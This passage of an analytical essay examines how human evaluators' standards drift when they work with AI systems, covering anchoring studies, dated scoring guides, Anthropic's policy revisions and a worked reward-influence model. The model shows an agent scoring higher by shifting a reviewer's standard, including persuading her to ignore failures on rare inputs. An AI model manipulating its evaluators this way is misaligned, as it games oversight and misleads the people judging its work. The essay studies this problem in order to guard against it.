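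The radiologists who decided first also rarely changed their diagnoses. They revised 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the tool. When they saw something the tool had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group. They may have become attached to their own first answer instead of the tool's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of mammograms, likewise cautions that readers who see their earlier verdict next to the AI's output are not making a fresh judgment.

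*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports a larger online experiment that found a clearer benefit. In it, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI advised them and was right 75% of the time. Some people simply saw its advice with an explanation. Others used designs that made them think before accepting the advice, for example by having them wait for it. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple design and 48% with the more demanding ones. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple design and 27% with the demanding ones, compared with 49% for people without any AI. The demanding designs therefore recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. These figures pool several designs, so they do not isolate the effect of deciding before seeing the advice.

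Employers may have trouble getting people to keep up such a habit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective designs frustrating. Time pressure adds to the difficulty. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that it moved pathologists' judgments further towards an AI's prediction.

Recording reviewers' confidence along with their verdicts may help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after adjusting for who was right. The analysis covered only 27 people, but if the result holds more widely, confident reviewers will resist an AI's advice whether it is good or bad.

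Even if a recorded verdict doesn't improve decisions, it lets an employer measure how the reviewer uses the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

| First verdict | AI's advice | What she does | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her verdict | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI |
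| Wrong | Right | Keeps her verdict | Incorrect self-reliance |

If a code reviewer records a verdict before seeing the AI's and the two agree, nobody can tell whether she then relied on the AI. Without that first verdict, her employer can't tell in any case. The employer also has to know the right answer, so the method works best on code with deliberately planted errors.

If a reviewer records her verdict before reading the agent's answer, that answer cannot influence the verdict. But if a year of working with the agent has changed her standard, the verdict will already reflect that change.

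### A dated scoring guide

A scoring guide lists the criteria for a judgment and describes what earns each score. If a team writes one before it starts using an AI system, evaluators can later apply the original criteria even if their preferences have changed.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a guide of this kind for judging how AI models report the news. The team interviewed senior experts about real AI outputs, drafted criteria, and revised the draft against examples until other experts could apply it consistently. The criteria then stayed fixed while the team built an automated judge to imitate the experts' scores, adjusting the judge whenever its scores differed from theirs. The team also aims to keep about 65% of the test questions from one round to the next so that it can compare results over time.

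Finalizing the criteria only after the experts have seen examples is a sensible compromise. It lets them discover what they care about, but does not let them loosen the criteria later because a model does badly. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for people who use language models as judges, has an item on whether they changed their criteria after tuning the judge. Readers need to know this because a team can raise almost any score by changing what counts as good.

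However, people's reading of a guide can change even if its wording stays the same. A reviewer may take "handles unusual inputs adequately" to mean ten test cases in January and two in December. A guide should therefore include scored examples, which work like the reference items discussed earlier.

Employers also need a rule for amending the guide. Each amendment could include the date, the proposer's name, the reason, and an example that scores differently under the old and new wording. Someone other than the proposer should approve it. The team should then score one batch of work under both versions, so that nobody mistakes a change in the guide for a change in the AI.

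### A developer's published safety framework

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

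Version 2.2 was itself a revision, which took effect on 14 May 2025. It narrowed the security standard for the level known as ASL-3, so that safeguards no longer had to stop theft by employees with sophisticated inside access. About a week later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, having released all its previous models under the baseline level. Anthropic (2026) describes the revision as minor, but one critic objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

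Version 3.0, in February 2026, changed much more. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Anthropic also turned some of its strictest security requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, and removed a threshold for models able to do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. The remaining threshold for AI research applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

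In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. First, thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, no company could provide some of the later safeguards alone. Williams and Freund also cite the policy's argument that Anthropic would fall behind less careful developers if it slowed down and they did not. The old thresholds also gave the company an incentive not to admit that it had reached them, because doing so would be expensive.

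Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments. They also object that Anthropic still largely grades itself. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. In Anthropic's defence, Williams and Freund point out that it did not lower any safeguards already in place and now publishes regular risk reports. They think it better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise the company would not follow. The old policy also had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. The first version limited this clause to an "extreme emergency", but the second broadened it.

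A threshold that is too vague to apply is a fault in the standard and a good reason to amend it. Competition makes a commitment harder to keep, but it is not evidence that the danger is smaller than Anthropic thought in 2023. The company could reasonably give weight to both reasons, as long as it considers them separately.

None of this shows that working with AI models made Anthropic's staff more tolerant of risk. Outsiders can at least see what changed, because the company published each version and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists dated revisions going back to 2023. But the company could make these revisions itself, while the bookkeeper cannot withdraw her directive alone. A developer that wanted a firmer commitment could require an outside body's approval for any amendment that lowers a safeguard.

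### The case against freezing a standard

People often learn what they want only by looking at what an AI system produces. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, nine professionals who build products with language models graded a model's attempts to pick out names and other entities from 100 tweets. Their criteria changed even within sessions of about an hour.

Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two in the second group began by rejecting any output that contained an entry other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether the model should turn the hashtag "#Nike" into the entity "Nike", a question they had not considered before. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant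 said.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before grading some outputs, because people need to grade to find their criteria, even though grading itself requires criteria. Trying to be consistent can even make the grades less accurate. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to match earlier grades.

Revising criteria after seeing outputs can also make them worse. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* compared the criteria people set before and after seeing outputs, and asked how far the changes were real improvements or just reactions to those particular outputs. Evaluators have no reason to write a criterion for a mistake the model never makes, and they may come to accept a mistake it always makes as normal. The study also suggests that people who see the same outputs tend to revise their views in the same direction. Their agreement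 afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the revision was right.

An early standard can also be wrong. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were mostly chatbots. Two and a half years later, they could use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. A reviewer who had to keep her 2023 rules would have no rule for an agent that deletes files.

### Which standard should count

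*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically. Developers usually train an AI system to earn the highest total score from a person, and assume that the person's way of scoring stays the same. The paper's model allows it to change, including as a result of the system's actions. The symbol θ stands for everything about a person that affects their scores, such as beliefs, preferences and mood.

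Suppose that an agent submits code to the reviewer for two weeks. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be what it submits in each week, and *R*(θ, *a*) the score that she would give to *a* in state θ. She is in state θ₀ at the start, θ₁ after the first week and θ₂ at the end. The agent's total score could then be any of these:

Initial standard: *R*(θ₀, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₀, *a*₂)

Current standard: *R*(θ₀, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₁, *a*₂)

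Final standard: *R*(θ₂, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₂, *a*₂)

Each week the agent can submit either long or short code. At first, she gives long code 5 points and short code 2. A week of short code changes her standard for good, and from then on she gives long code 1 point and short code 9. With these invented numbers, the totals are:

| Weeks 1 and 2 | Initial standard | Current standard | Final standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
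| Long, long | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Short, short | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Short, long | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Long, short | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 9 = 10 |

The agent does best by her initial standard if it never submits short code, but by her current or final standard it does best if it submits short code from the start and changes her mind.

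The table doesn't contain enough information to show whether that is good. If the short code lacks only comments that nobody reads, scoring by her initial standard would block useful learning. If the code fails on rare inputs and the agent has persuaded her not to care about them, scoring by her current or final standard would reward the agent for misleading her. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples.

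The current and final standards can also give different results. If she had given the first week of short code 0 points instead of 2, two weeks of it would score 0 + 9 = 9 by her current standard, less than the 10 for long code. The final standard would still give it 18. Adding a third week would make influence worthwhile by her current standard too, because short code would score 0 + 9 + 9 = 18 and long code 15. A system that plans further ahead has more time to make up the points it loses while changing someone's mind. A short horizon is not safe either, because clickbait gets clicks at once and a system that looks only one step ahead ignores the trust it loses later.

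Common training methods resemble these choices. Video recommenders learn from what people click on at the time, which is close to the current standard. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to the final standard, because a persuasive answer can affect the person before they judge it. A developer that first learns what people want and then trains a system on that fixed record uses something like the initial standard.

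Holding an AI system to a person's initial standard does not remove every incentive to influence that person. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that follows his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. A standard that is initial for one version of an agent may also have been shaped by an earlier version. If an employer records a reviewer's standard after a year with the agent and trains the next version on it, that standard preserves whatever influence the agent has already had.

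Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring, and each either rewards some unwanted influence or forbids too much. One uses the standards people would have had without the system, which an employer could estimate from evaluators who haven't been exposed to it. This discounts the system's persuasion, but also anything useful it taught people. Another allows only behaviour that would score at least as well as doing nothing under every standard a person might come to hold. If long code is the default and the reviewer initially prefers it, this rule would forbid all short code, even when it is harmless.

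### Values and mistakes look alike

An employer cannot learn the reviewer's real values from her behaviour alone, however closely or long she is watched. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things, a person's wants and the "planner" that turns those wants into actions. The planner includes every bias and mistake. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants.

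Suppose the reviewer approves code that fails on rare inputs. She may want reliable code but miss the faults, or she may not care about rare inputs and be reviewing as she intends. She may also want the opposite of what she seems to want and fail at it every time. This last explanation is absurd, but it predicts the same approvals as the other two. Observing her for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows her behaviour perfectly.

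Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, does not work for inferring a person's values from her behavior. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that she wants to do exactly what she does and never errs. A sensible explanation, with a realistic list of her biases, takes longer to state. Another explanation, in which all her values are reversed, is about as simple as the sensible one.

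People understand each other anyway because they share assumptions about what others want and which mistakes are common. Seeded errors can separate lost skill from a changed standard only if the employer assumes that a reviewer who lists a fault but approves the code has accepted the fault. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data. For the same reason, no record of the reviewer's ratings can settle whether her new standard is a better value or a mistake, so someone has to decide what would count as a legitimate change.

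### Marks of a legitimate change

One obvious mark is that the person approves of the change afterwards. This works fairly well for patients who recover, because the illness that distorted their judgment has gone. But an evaluator's approval is unreliable if the influence that changed her standard also shaped her opinion of the change.

Suppose that half of the changes in reviewers' standards are improvements and half are harmful. Reviewers later approve of 95% of the improvements, but also of 90% of the harmful changes, because they now judge by the new standard. A reviewer's approval then raises the chance that her change was an improvement only from 50% to 95 / (95 + 90), or about 51%. Approval from an independent judge who approved of 80% of the improvements and 20% of the harmful changes would raise it to 80%. These figures are invented, but approval is weak evidence of improvement whenever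 the two approval rates are close.

Regret is more informative than satisfaction. With the same figures, reviewers regret 5% of improvements and 10% of harmful changes, so regret raises the chance that a change was harmful from 50% to 67%. An employer should therefore ask reviewers whether they regret a change, but give little weight to their satisfaction with it.

Approval by the earlier self avoids this problem, but may block learning. Last year's reviewer would have rejected short code even if all it lacked was useless comments. A better test is whether she would have approved of how her standards changed. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish what people want from how they want their preferences to form. They discuss the view that hidden influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have a preference,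 whereas learning is acceptable. Before using the agent, the reviewer could write, "I will relax a rule if tests show that breaking it does no harm, but not because the agent keeps breaking it." This lets her learn things she did not expect, but it requires a record of what changed her mind, since people are often wrong about their own reasons.

Her employer could also present her reasons to unexposed evaluators. If they are persuaded, the change probably does not depend on having grown used to the agent. They should see the evidence and her explanation, but not the agent's, because AI systems can argue persuasively for false conclusions. The test can also reject a good change, because some of what she learned may be hard to put into words, and people who have seen few outputs may not appreciate it. Letting them grade a few dozen outputs would help, but it would also give them some exposure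 to the agent.

The remaining test is whether the new standard persists after some time without the system. If the evaluator returns to her old standard after a month of other work, the new one may have depended on habit or on the system's daily explanations. But the result is weak evidence of whether the new standard is better, because a false belief can last for years and a good lesson can fade without practice. The test is most useful for catching changes that disappear quickly.

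Each test can give a wrong result, but the tests tend to err for different reasons. The evaluator's earlier self is too attached to the old standard, the present self is too attached to the new one, and unexposed evaluators may lack experience. An amendment that passes several tests therefore has more support than one that passes a single test.

### One amendment taken through the tests

An employer could examine the change from "all" to "most" that the two participants wanted in this way. Suppose a company uses a language model to list the people, firms and products mentioned in social-media posts, and other software then alerts each firm on the list. The scoring guide, which the company wrote before it used the model, requires every entry to be a proper noun. After three months of grading, an evaluator proposes requiring only that most entries be proper nouns.

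She is satisfied with the new rule and says the old one was unrealistic. Her opinion is weak evidence, since three months of lists with stray words in them could have led her to it even if the old rule was realistic.

Next, the company checks the note she wrote at the start, in which she agreed to relax a rule if breaking it turned out to be harmless. Her first reason for the amendment is that the model almost never produces a perfect list, which describes the model's usual output rather than the company's needs. Her second reason is better. She traced 200 stray words and found that the alert software discarded 194 because they matched no firm. The company accepts the change for the second reason, but only for stray words that the software discards.

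Three unexposed evaluators then read her evidence and grade 30 lists. They agree that a stray "shoes" does no harm, but they notice that the other six words all caused false alerts, including "apple" in a post about fruit. They also point out that under the new rule a ten-entry list could pass with four wrong entries. They suggest a narrower amendment that allows any number of stray words as long as none triggers an alert.

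Finally, the evaluator spends a month on other work and then grades some of the old lists again. She still accepts harmless words such as "shoes", but she no longer accepts messy lists and is surprised that she once passed one with four wrong entries.

The company adopts the narrower rule, dates it and records the reasons. It grades the same 100 old lists under all three versions of the rule. Forty pass under the original, 85 would have passed under the "most" version, and 70 pass under the narrower one. For the next few months it reports results under both the original and the narrower rule, because otherwise the rise from 40 to 70 would look like an improvement in the model.
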